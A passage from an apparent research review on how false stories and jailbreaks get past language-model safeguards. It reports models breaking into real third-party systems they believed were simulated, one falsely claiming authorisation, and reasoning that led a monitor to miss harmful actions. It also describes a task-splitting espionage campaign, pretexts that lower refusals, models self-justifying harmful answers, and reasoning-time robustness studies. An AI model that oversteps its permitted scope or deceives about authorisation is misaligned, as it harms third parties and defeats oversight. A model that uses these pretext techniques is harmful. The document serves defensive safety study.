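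Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of computer output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the output as real after only about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise didn't address the question. An unreleased research model of similar capability, involved in another of the incidents, showed the same bias to a lesser degree. It read 31% of the evidence as real while investigating the question, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone.

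Anthropic's researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the original upload only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

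Mythos 5 also tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, recognised that it was real, and wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. When researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation,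 it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

A model can therefore see through one part of a pretext and still act on another. If a model like Opus 4.7 will accept that a target's owner has agreed to the attack, the attacker doesn't need to convince it that the target is fake.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person:

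| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Capability doesn't explain this pattern. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the group, but it did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 and more often than Sonnet 5. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. In separate scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than all the older models, which Anthropic attributes partly to additional alignment training.

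The percentages are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models that called the setting a simulation were also correct in this test. Still, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had said the environment was simulated, which is the belief that a false story about the setting is meant to create.

A model's false assumption can also mislead the program that monitors it. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Opus 4.8 on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With Mythos 5's written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as fake. Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. In this case, withholding the model's reasoning from the monitor also helped.

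### A false claim to be the developer

Lies about identity raise a different problem, because a conversation may contain no evidence about who is typing. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) falsely told five models that the user had helped to develop them. None accepted the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers. The researchers prepared those answers outside the conversation, using public documents and detailed engineering explanations.

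Claude refused to set the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one, but maintained that good answers would show knowledge but not prove identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each set a test and accepted the user as a developer based on the answers. Mistral had asked about an undisclosed data set and private evaluation methods, so it had no record to compare the answers with. It accepted them because they sounded like what a developer would know.

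More knowledge wouldn't fix this. A more capable model could ask harder questions, but an impostor could find the answers in public or leaked documents, or get them from another model. If the answer is truly secret, the model may not know it. Claude and ChatGPT avoided the mistake by recognising what a test of knowledge can't prove, which takes judgment more than technical knowledge.

Believing the false claim seems to have done little damage. Qwen and Mistral said the user's new status gave no extra access or permissions, although this was only their own account of what would change. Llama claimed to see details of the computer system it was running on, some of which were wrong, but it still refused to give out passwords and other secrets. The paper reports one outcome per model, and the models come from different companies, so it doesn't show whether capability affected the outcomes.

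### When the story contains no mistake

A careful attacker can invent a story that fits the request. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators claimed that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

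Genuine security testers also scan networks and try passwords, and they describe their work in the same way. A model that saw one of these tasks, along with the claim about defensive testing, had little evidence that the claim was false, and a more capable model would have had the same few facts. The evidence was in the pattern across many tasks, and Anthropic writes that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

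Attackers can also learn which stories work, since models respond strongly to the purpose a user states. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models from 2026 to write misleading replies to 80 claims, for example by attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The share of requests that each model refused depended on the stated purpose:

| Stated purpose | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
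|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples for debate students | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A political campaign | 85.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Open intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused most users who admitted that they wanted to manipulate people, but almost none who claimed to be teaching, so manipulators could usually get help by lying about their purpose. The models did adapt their answers to teaching, naming the trick they were demonstrating in 89% to 99% of responses, but someone who wanted the material for propaganda could delete the label.

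Kanke's prompts differed in other ways besides the stated purpose, including the answer format, so the purpose may not explain the whole effect. Misleading debating tactics do limited harm, so it may be sensible to help people who say they are teachers, even if some of them are lying.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

No reader can tell an honest person from a liar if both send the same message in the same circumstances. The message can still be evidence about the risk if one group is more likely to send it than the other. Bayes' rule, used earlier to weigh a persuader's reasons, applies here too, and it is easier to follow when counting people.

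Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for the same sensitive information, and 9,800 of them are honest and 200 (2%) are malicious. Suppose also that 30% of the honest askers state a profession that would justify the request, while only 10% of the malicious ones think to do so. Then 2,940 honest askers and 20 malicious ones state a profession. About 0.7% of this group is malicious, so the model has good reason to be more helpful to people who state a profession.

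Now suppose malicious askers learn that the claim works, and 90% of them start using it. The claim now comes from the same 2,940 honest people and 180 malicious ones, which raises the risk to 5.8%. That is higher than the 2% risk among all askers, so stating a profession has become a reason for greater caution. The honest professionals haven't changed what they say, and nothing in any individual message shows that the claim now signals a higher risk.

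A model that can spot some false stories will do better. Suppose it flags half of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones:

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% |
| States a profession, before liars learn | 2,940 | 20 | 0.7% |
| States a profession, after liars learn | 2,940 | 180 | 5.8% |
| After liars learn, not flagged | 2,881 | 90 | 3.0% |
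| After liars learn, flagged | 59 | 90 | 60% |

The detector nearly halves the risk, but an unflagged claim still carries a 3.0% risk, more than the 2% among all askers. The model wrongly flags only 2% of honest claims, but about 40% of the people it flags are honest because honest people far outnumber dishonest ones.

If a more capable model caught 90% of the false stories with the same rate of false alarms, the risk among unflagged claims would fall to about 0.6%. But this would work only if liars kept making mistakes that the model could find. If they learned to write exactly what honest professionals write, the model would flag 2% of each group, and the risk would return to 5.8%, however capable the model was.

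These figures are invented, and the real shares are hard to know, but they show why a model that judges each story well may still give harmful help. They also show why developers can't permanently settle how much trust a claim deserves, since attackers change their stories in response.

### Rules for claims that nobody has checked

Since a model can't sort identical messages into true and false, it has to choose one way of responding to everyone who sends them. Whether helping is worthwhile then depends on the stakes as well as the risk. If each honest asker gains a benefit *b* from an answer and each malicious one does harm *h*, helping everyone does more good than harm when:

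**h ÷ b < honest askers ÷ malicious askers**

If one misuse does 100 times as much harm as one honest use does good, helping is worthwhile when only 20 malicious askers state a profession, because there are then 147 honest askers for each malicious one. When 180 malicious askers state one, the ratio falls to about 16, and helping would do more harm than good. Among claims the detector doesn't flag, the ratio is about 32. This calculation assumes that refusing does no harm and that a refused attacker can't get the information elsewhere.

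Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic wants it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best overall. Claude should refuse to give some dangerous help even if only a tiny fraction of askers would misuse it, but it can give help that could do little harm even if most askers mean ill. A claim to be a doctor can therefore justify more detail about medicines, but not help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

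Such a rule requires the model to judge how harmful the answer could be and who is likely to ask for it, rather than whether a particular person is lying. Greater capability may help with both judgements. The rule also means that some honest people with good reasons get less help than they should.

### What outside verification adds

A developer can do better by obtaining evidence that doesn't depend on what the user writes. Suppose the developer uses an outside check on the 3,120 people in the example who state a profession after the liars have learned to do so. If 90% of the honest people and 1% of the impostors pass, about 2,646 honest people and two malicious ones remain, and the risk falls from 5.8% to 0.07%. But 294 honest people fail the check.

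Abbas and Xu argue that this evidence has to reach the model through a channel that neither the user nor the model can alter. In their design, a separate system confirms the user's identity and records who vouched for it, how reliable the confirmation is and when it expires. The software uses this record, not the model's opinion of the user, to decide what the user may do. If it relied on the model's opinion, a model that mistakenly accepted someone as a developer could write that conclusion into its notes, and another part of the system might later treat it as fact.

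Confirming someone's profession doesn't reveal what they intend to do. A real security tester can attack a company without permission, and a thief can steal a tester's account. For some requests, it is more useful to verify permission for the particular task, for instance with a list of systems the owner has agreed to let someone attack. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, none of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

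## Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and users or developers can often set how long it works. This makes thinking time a convenient form of capability to study, because the model has the same parameters and safety training at every setting, while two commercial models differ in both. If an attack works less often at a higher setting, the cause is either the extra reasoning or chance.

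Written reasoning lets a model restate a request, work out its likely purpose and recall the relevant rule before answering. For example, a user claiming to be a road worker might ask for a quiet saw to use on a stop sign at night. A model that answers immediately may rely on the official-sounding claim, but reasoning first may lead it to consider that the user may plan to steal the sign.

Written reasoning can also do harm, because each step may introduce an error and the model may produce an excuse for helping. *Self-Jailbreaking* describes models that invented innocent users to justify answering harmful requests. These models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests before they were trained in mathematics or programming, and between 60% and 95% afterwards. After the training, they still labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them.

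### Attacks that failed as reasoning grew

In the best-known experiment on thinking time, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that are now long out of date, and varied how much reasoning each model did. They didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

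Most of the tests were deliberately artificial. The model received an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that it was instructed to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one or times seven. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote an attack, was shown how it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times.

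More examples or more tries helped the attacker. But for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page the model had to read. In a few tests, a little more reasoning initially made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted, as with encoded requests.

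Some of the automated attacks were false stories, such as a claim that a system fault had changed how the model should report its answers. The model didn't have to work out whether the claim was true, because its instructions already ruled out everything in the block.

The team also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests, scoring the worst tenth of the answers to each request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The jailbreaks were of many kinds, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain applied to pretexts.

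Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This second comparison is biased towards longer reasoning, because every prompt reused at the lowest level had already beaten a model that reasoned for longer, while those reused at the highest had beaten only models that reasoned for less time.

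### Where longer reasoning made no difference

The clearest exception involved requests whose harmfulness was open to interpretation. The researchers gave their automated attacker a harmful question and let it find any wording that would draw out relevant information. The attacker usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. An early tactic was to remove signs of bad intent, for instance by presenting the question as educational.

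In another test, the attacker was just as free in what it could write, but it tried to make the model break rules that left no room for interpretation. Longer reasoning did reduce the attacker's success in that test. The two results therefore seem to differ because of how clearly the rules applied.

Rewording requests in the past tense had a similar effect. Attacks that relied on many examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time on the past-tense versions, and more reasoning didn't seem to help. In one case, the model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but answered when asked how people had done so in previous years. Its answer described copying and paraphrasing in general terms and discussed how to prevent them. The automated grader counted this as a failure, but the researchers thought the answer broke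 no rule.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules rather than to a lack of robustness. That may be right about the plagiarism answer, which would be useful to a teacher. But this explanation provides little reassurance about pretexts, which work in much the same way. The attacker replaces a bad purpose with an acceptable one, so the model evaluates a request that its rules may allow. More careful reasoning can then make the model more confident that it should help.

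The paper also lists what a model needs to respond safely. The model has to tell instructions apart from other text, its developers have to write rules that cover the situation, and it has to know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. The experiments show that longer reasoning helps a model apply rules, but not that it can make up for missing or vague ones.

Longer reasoning also doesn't help in every case. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was median length. Difficult prompts might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, but the researchers also found models stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can exploit a model's dependence on reasoning by getting it to think too little or about the wrong thing.

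### Smaller models and reasoning that attackers can read

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), by cutting the reasoning short or prompting the model to continue.

The smaller models also did better with longer reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt told the model exactly what to protect or ignore.

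Extra reasoning made almost no difference on plain harmful requests, which came with no such instruction. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that the requests were too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle. It's also possible that the model usually identified the harm at once, so its answer depended on how readily it complied with harmful requests rather than on further reasoning.

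The benefit reversed when the team judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. In the test with planted instructions, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning that stayed free of unsafe text fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. For harmful requests, models' scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. An attacker who can read the reasoning may find the forbidden information there even if the model refuses.

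Part of this follows from length alone, because each extra token is another chance for something unsafe to appear. If each token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one unsafe token would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to change the final answer gains nothing from an unsafe sentence that the model goes on to reject, but someone after a secret or a set of instructions may need to see it only once. Many companies hide their models' reasoning for reasons like this, but hiding it doesn't help if the model can take actions while it reasons. When the team simulated such a model with Phi-4, it avoided unsafe actions in 100% of cases at first, but in only about 87% as its reasoning grew longer.

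### Working out what a request is for

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that reasoning can uncover a hidden purpose. They split 100 harmful requests into incomplete pieces, sometimes scattered through a long book, and ended each prompt with a neutral question. The prompts contained no false story, but the model had to infer what the person wanted, as it must to see through a pretext.

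Extra reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, most when the purpose of a request was hardest to find. When the pieces of a harmful request were scattered through about 64,000 tokens of text, the model avoided giving a fully harmful answer 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%.

The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. At low effort, when its reasoning was shorter, the model put the pieces together but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%. The share of cases in which it gave a warning but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Longer reasoning therefore mostly improved recognition, though Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not be the only cause.

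Greater caution toward all requests could also reduce harmful answers. The researchers didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests at each effort level. But at its standard setting, GPT-OSS-20B correctly completed 95% to 100% of harmless tasks split into similar pieces, so it wasn't refusing every task that came in pieces.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are much more sceptical that reasoning helps with safety. They studied four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. A simple classifier, given a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning, could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

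An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, because a person can also guess the right answer before checking it. To test whether the reasoning changed the answer, the team cut it off after the first fifth and had the model answer several times from that point. The answers nearly always agreed with one another. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

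Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Three of the four models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious with both, so no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. A model can often recognise an ordinary harmful request as soon as it has read it, but it can recognise one scattered in pieces only after combining them. Pretexts probably fall somewhere in between. Longer reasoning adds little if a model can see straight away that a story is a familiar excuse, but it might help the model notice a contradiction between two details that are far apart. All four models in the study that found less benefit from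 reasoning were small or medium-sized, and larger ones might also make better use of their reasoning.

### Which models gain from thinking

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning helps most where a model is already robust. On their account, a model can use extra thinking against an attack only if its training has prepared it to follow instructions on that kind of input, and the benefit grows as its training data more closely resemble the parts of the attack.

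They developed the idea to explain why reasoning had done so little against images altered to fool a model. In OpenAI's tests, such attacks had worked 46% of the time against a version of o1, and still worked 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald and colleagues told three image-reading models to ignore text planted in a picture. The instruction made the model with the most earlier training against altered images much harder to attack, made no clear difference to the model with moderate training, and made the model with none easier to attack. In another experiment, the team trained the image-processing part of a reasoning model to withstand such changes, and longer reasoning then helped the model more.

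This hypothesis fits encoded requests better than pretexts. An altered image, like a difficult code, stops a model from reading its input properly, but a pretext is usually in plain language. If the hypothesis also holds for pretexts, reasoning should help more against the kinds of false story that safety training covered than against new kinds. The team didn't test this prediction.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones when misleading text appears inside their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed text inside the reasoning of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as if the models had written it. Larger models were better at recognising unhelpful reasoning when asked about it. But when their reasoning began with a short passage about an unrelated problem, the smallest model in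 one family scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest on the problem they were asked to solve.

The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to check its work, but it checked only its steps and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. A model that accepts a false story could likewise check every detail of a plan for a security test without checking whether anyone had authorised the test.

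Yang and colleagues then put requests for harmful information in the models' reasoning, and the smallest model in each of three families resisted best. When they put almost the same text in the user's message instead, the larger models resisted better in the one family they report on. A pretext normally arrives in the user's message, so the second result is more relevant. The first matters when a model reads web pages or other outside material while it reasons, since an attacker may have written some of it.

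### Training models to reason about rules

Developers can also train a model to use its thinking time for safety, as OpenAI did with o1 through a method it calls deliberative alignment. Besides training o1 on the examples of rule-based reasoning described earlier, OpenAI used a second model with access to the rules to score o1's new answers and reward the better ones. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests.

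That is better than most safety training achieves, since models usually improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other. But o1 differed from the other three models in much more than its safety training. The blogger thezvi also points out, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, that people had designed the jailbreaks to work on models without that training.

Outside researchers have tried similar methods on open models. *STAR-1* is a set of about a thousand examples in which a model reasons through requests under written rules for eight kinds of harm. *STAR-1* (2025) drew those rules up from the published policies of AI companies, because earlier work hadn't released any that others could train on. Ri and colleagues measured what the examples did to models that could already reason:

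| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

The training changed how often the models refused far more than it changed how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. If answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one count as equal mistakes, the average error rate fell by only about three percentage points for Qwen and two for Phi, and rose by nearly eight for GPT-OSS. OpenAI had already given GPT-OSS safety training, which the new examples may have partly undone.

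Fu and colleagues tested the same examples on a 7-billion-parameter model, and learning the rules helped more when the harm was obvious. The model went from resisting 72% of openly harmful requests to resisting all of them. When it had to piece the request together, it resisted only 55%, up from 34%. It also refused 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

A model's existing ability seems to affect how well it uses written rules. When Pathmanathan and Huang gave safety rules to the larger models they used as teachers, the biggest responded most safely. A few safety examples can also undo some of the damage done by other training. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to a 7-billion-parameter model's training brought its refusal rate on harmful requests above 95% without hurting its performance on reasoning tasks. Those requests contained no pretext, so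 the test covers excuses the model generated itself, not ones a user supplied.

The most useful evidence on stories told by users still comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Llama models to reason under written guidelines. The trained models resisted nearly all role-play prompts from the web but still often complied when prompts used persuasion. This may be because a model can apply a rule about role play without establishing any facts, since harmful instructions are just as usable when a fictional character gives them. A persuasive reason, however, may be true, in which case the rules may allow the model to help.

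Companies also credit training and written rules for the safety of their 2026 models, but their reports don't isolate the effect of thinking time. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this to new training techniques. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its own chat application, where the model receives written safety instructions, than when developers used it without them.

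### Whether longer thought exposes a false story

Longer reasoning can help a model recognize a false story if the prompt contains a clue. In the stop-sign example, the user wants a quiet saw at night, and a model with time to think can connect this with theft. The results with scattered requests show that extra reasoning helps models make such connections, at least when the pieces are plainly harmful together.

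If the asker leaves out the quiet saw and the late hour, the model will find no evidence against the story in the message, however long it reasons. It may even become more likely to accept the story, much as Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that the systems it was attacking were real.

Zaremba and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a judge and the developer's rules to the law. The comparison is useful for pretexts because a judge also depends on testimony. More time helps a judge notice contradictions in testimony and apply the law correctly, but even a careful judge can reach the wrong verdict if the testimony is false but consistent.

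Most of the large gains from longer reasoning came in tests where the truth of the story didn't matter. A model that must ignore everything in a marked block can ignore a lie without identifying it. Developers can write some rules for harmful requests the same way, such as a ban on helping with certain weapons, whoever asks and why. Longer reasoning should make a model better at applying such a rule to an elaborate story. But if the rule makes an exception for teachers or security testers, the model still has to decide whether to believe the person asking. None of these experiments compared true and false versions of the same claim to see whether longer reasoning improved that decision.

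## How useful the answer is once an attack succeeds

Suppose two models accept a user's claim to be a road worker and agree to help take down a stop sign. The weaker model advises choosing a suitable tool and working safely, while the stronger one names the tool and explains how to use it. A study that measures only whether models refuse would count one successful attack against each, even though only the stronger model's answer would help a thief.

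### Answers with nothing in them

In 2023, a team reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and published the beginning of a reply that looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack and read the full replies. GPT-4 didn't refuse, but its instructions were too general to be useful: make a plan, gather materials, put the pieces together and test the result.

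The team built a grader, also called StrongREJECT, in which a language model judges whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1:

**score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2**

A refusal scores 0. An answer with the top rating for convincingness (1) but only 2 out of 5 for specificity (0.25) scores 0.625.

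The researchers compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Checking for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 above. The phrase check also tended to rank attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the opposite order to the human raters (a rank correlation of −0.39, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT). Similarly, the translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested ranked first of eight when scored by refusal phrases but last under StrongREJECT's scoring rules.

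### The jailbreak tax

An attack can produce a poor answer because the model only partly complies, or because the attack makes it less capable. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, an open model retrained to remove its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so an attack can change only how well it answers. The attacks that overcame the most refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

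In the first version of the paper, Souly and colleagues also applied attacks to harmless exam questions from MMLU. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 35% when the questions were in ROT13, and to below 50% when they were in Hmong or Zulu.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as a share of the model's original accuracy:

**jailbreak tax = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) ÷ accuracy without attack**

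For GPT-4 and ROT13, the tax is (78 − 35) ÷ 78, or about 55%, and the absolute loss is 43 percentage points. A model that fell from 30% to 10% would lose only 20 points, but its tax would be higher, at 67%.

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, and few people can judge whether bomb instructions are correct. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used instructions or extra training to make models refuse maths and biology questions, then used eight attacks to get answers they could check. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead relied on the model's own safety training and reworded sums about everyday objects so that they involved bombs or drugs.

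Some successful attacks removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy, while others removed almost none. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt using role play, fiction and emotional appeals, removed 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on primary-school maths. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly. An attack's success rate was not clearly related to how much accuracy it removed. PAIR and a similar attack each got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, though attacks on that model removed up to 26% of its accuracy.

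More capable models didn't lose less accuracy when attacked. For most attacks, the loss was similarly high across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Some of the loss under PAIR may have occurred before the question reached the target model. GPT-4o mini rewrote the questions, and if it dropped a number from a maths problem, even the best target model couldn't give the right answer. But TAP, a similar attack, told the rewriting model to keep the question's core information and still removed more than 40% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest problems, so garbled questions probably don't explain the whole loss.

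### Twenty-eight attacks on Claude

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax did fall as models became more capable. They tested 28 attacks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen attacks encoded the question, and the other nine used role play, planted instructions and similar methods. Most of the 28 came from people experienced in attacking real systems, including outsiders who had submitted them to Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

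The harmless questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks of biology and scientific reasoning. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the message first, and kept the best score. This imitates an attacker who adjusts the prompt to get the best answers.

Averaged over all the attacks and benchmarks, the tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The absolute loss fell from 20.4 percentage points to 7.1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the results were:

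| Model | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

With maximum reasoning, Opus 4.6 answered more of these questions correctly under attack than any other model did without an attack. Reasoning accounts for only part of the fall in the tax. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6's average tax across the five benchmarks, calculated from the published accuracies, is about 11%, a third of Haiku's.

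Most of the loss that remained at maximum reasoning came from one benchmark on planning DNA cloning experiments. Accuracy there fell from 97.0% to 73.2% under attack, while the average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. Haiku lost fewer points on the cloning questions, falling from 57.6% to 39.7%, but only because it started lower.

The multiple-choice format probably makes weak models look more useful under attack than they are. Some versions of the test encoded the question but left the answer options in plain text, so a model that couldn't read the question could still guess. On one benchmark with four options per question, Haiku's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative drop of 33%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so Haiku lost nearly half of its accuracy above chance. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost about 3% of its accuracy above chance.

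The scoring could also have exaggerated Haiku's loss of accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues calculated accuracy only on questions where an attack had obtained an answer. Zhu and colleagues included every question and scored refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. If Haiku refused some prompts because they looked like attacks, part of its measured loss reflects those refusals rather than reduced ability.

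That difference in scoring may also help explain why the two studies disagree about capability. The attacks also differed, since the Anthropic team used fixed templates and codes, which preserve the question for any model able to read it, whereas PAIR can change the question.

### Codes cost more than stories

Two thirds of the attacks were encoded, so the averages reflect the effect of codes more than that of pretexts. The accuracy lost to complex codes shrank gradually from model to model as decoding improved. In GPQA transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79).

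The tax for role play and planted instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and generally stayed below 10% in more capable models. Sonnet 4 was the second-weakest model in the study, so further falls in the tax could do little to help an attacker using these methods. More capable models still gave better answers, but mainly because they were already better at the questions.

Attacks that added more text also tended to have a larger tax, meaning a greater loss in the answer's usefulness (a rank correlation of 0.69). The correlation was 0.72 among the nine unencoded attacks alone. A false job title adds only a few words, so it should barely reduce usefulness, though none of the nine attacks was that simple.

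An elaborate setting might make the answer less useful than a simple one would, partly because it changes the kind of text the model writes. Souly and colleagues found that Dolphin's answers often got worse when an attack asked it to write a poem first or to reply in the form of a Wikipedia article, although Dolphin could write both. Someone who asks for instructions inside a short story may likewise get a reply that is mostly story.

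### Reasoning and longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues found a larger tax on questions that needed more reasoning. They measured this need by comparing each model's accuracy with and without reasoning before it answered. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on a test of biological knowledge. The tax averaged 21.8% across the models on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology test.

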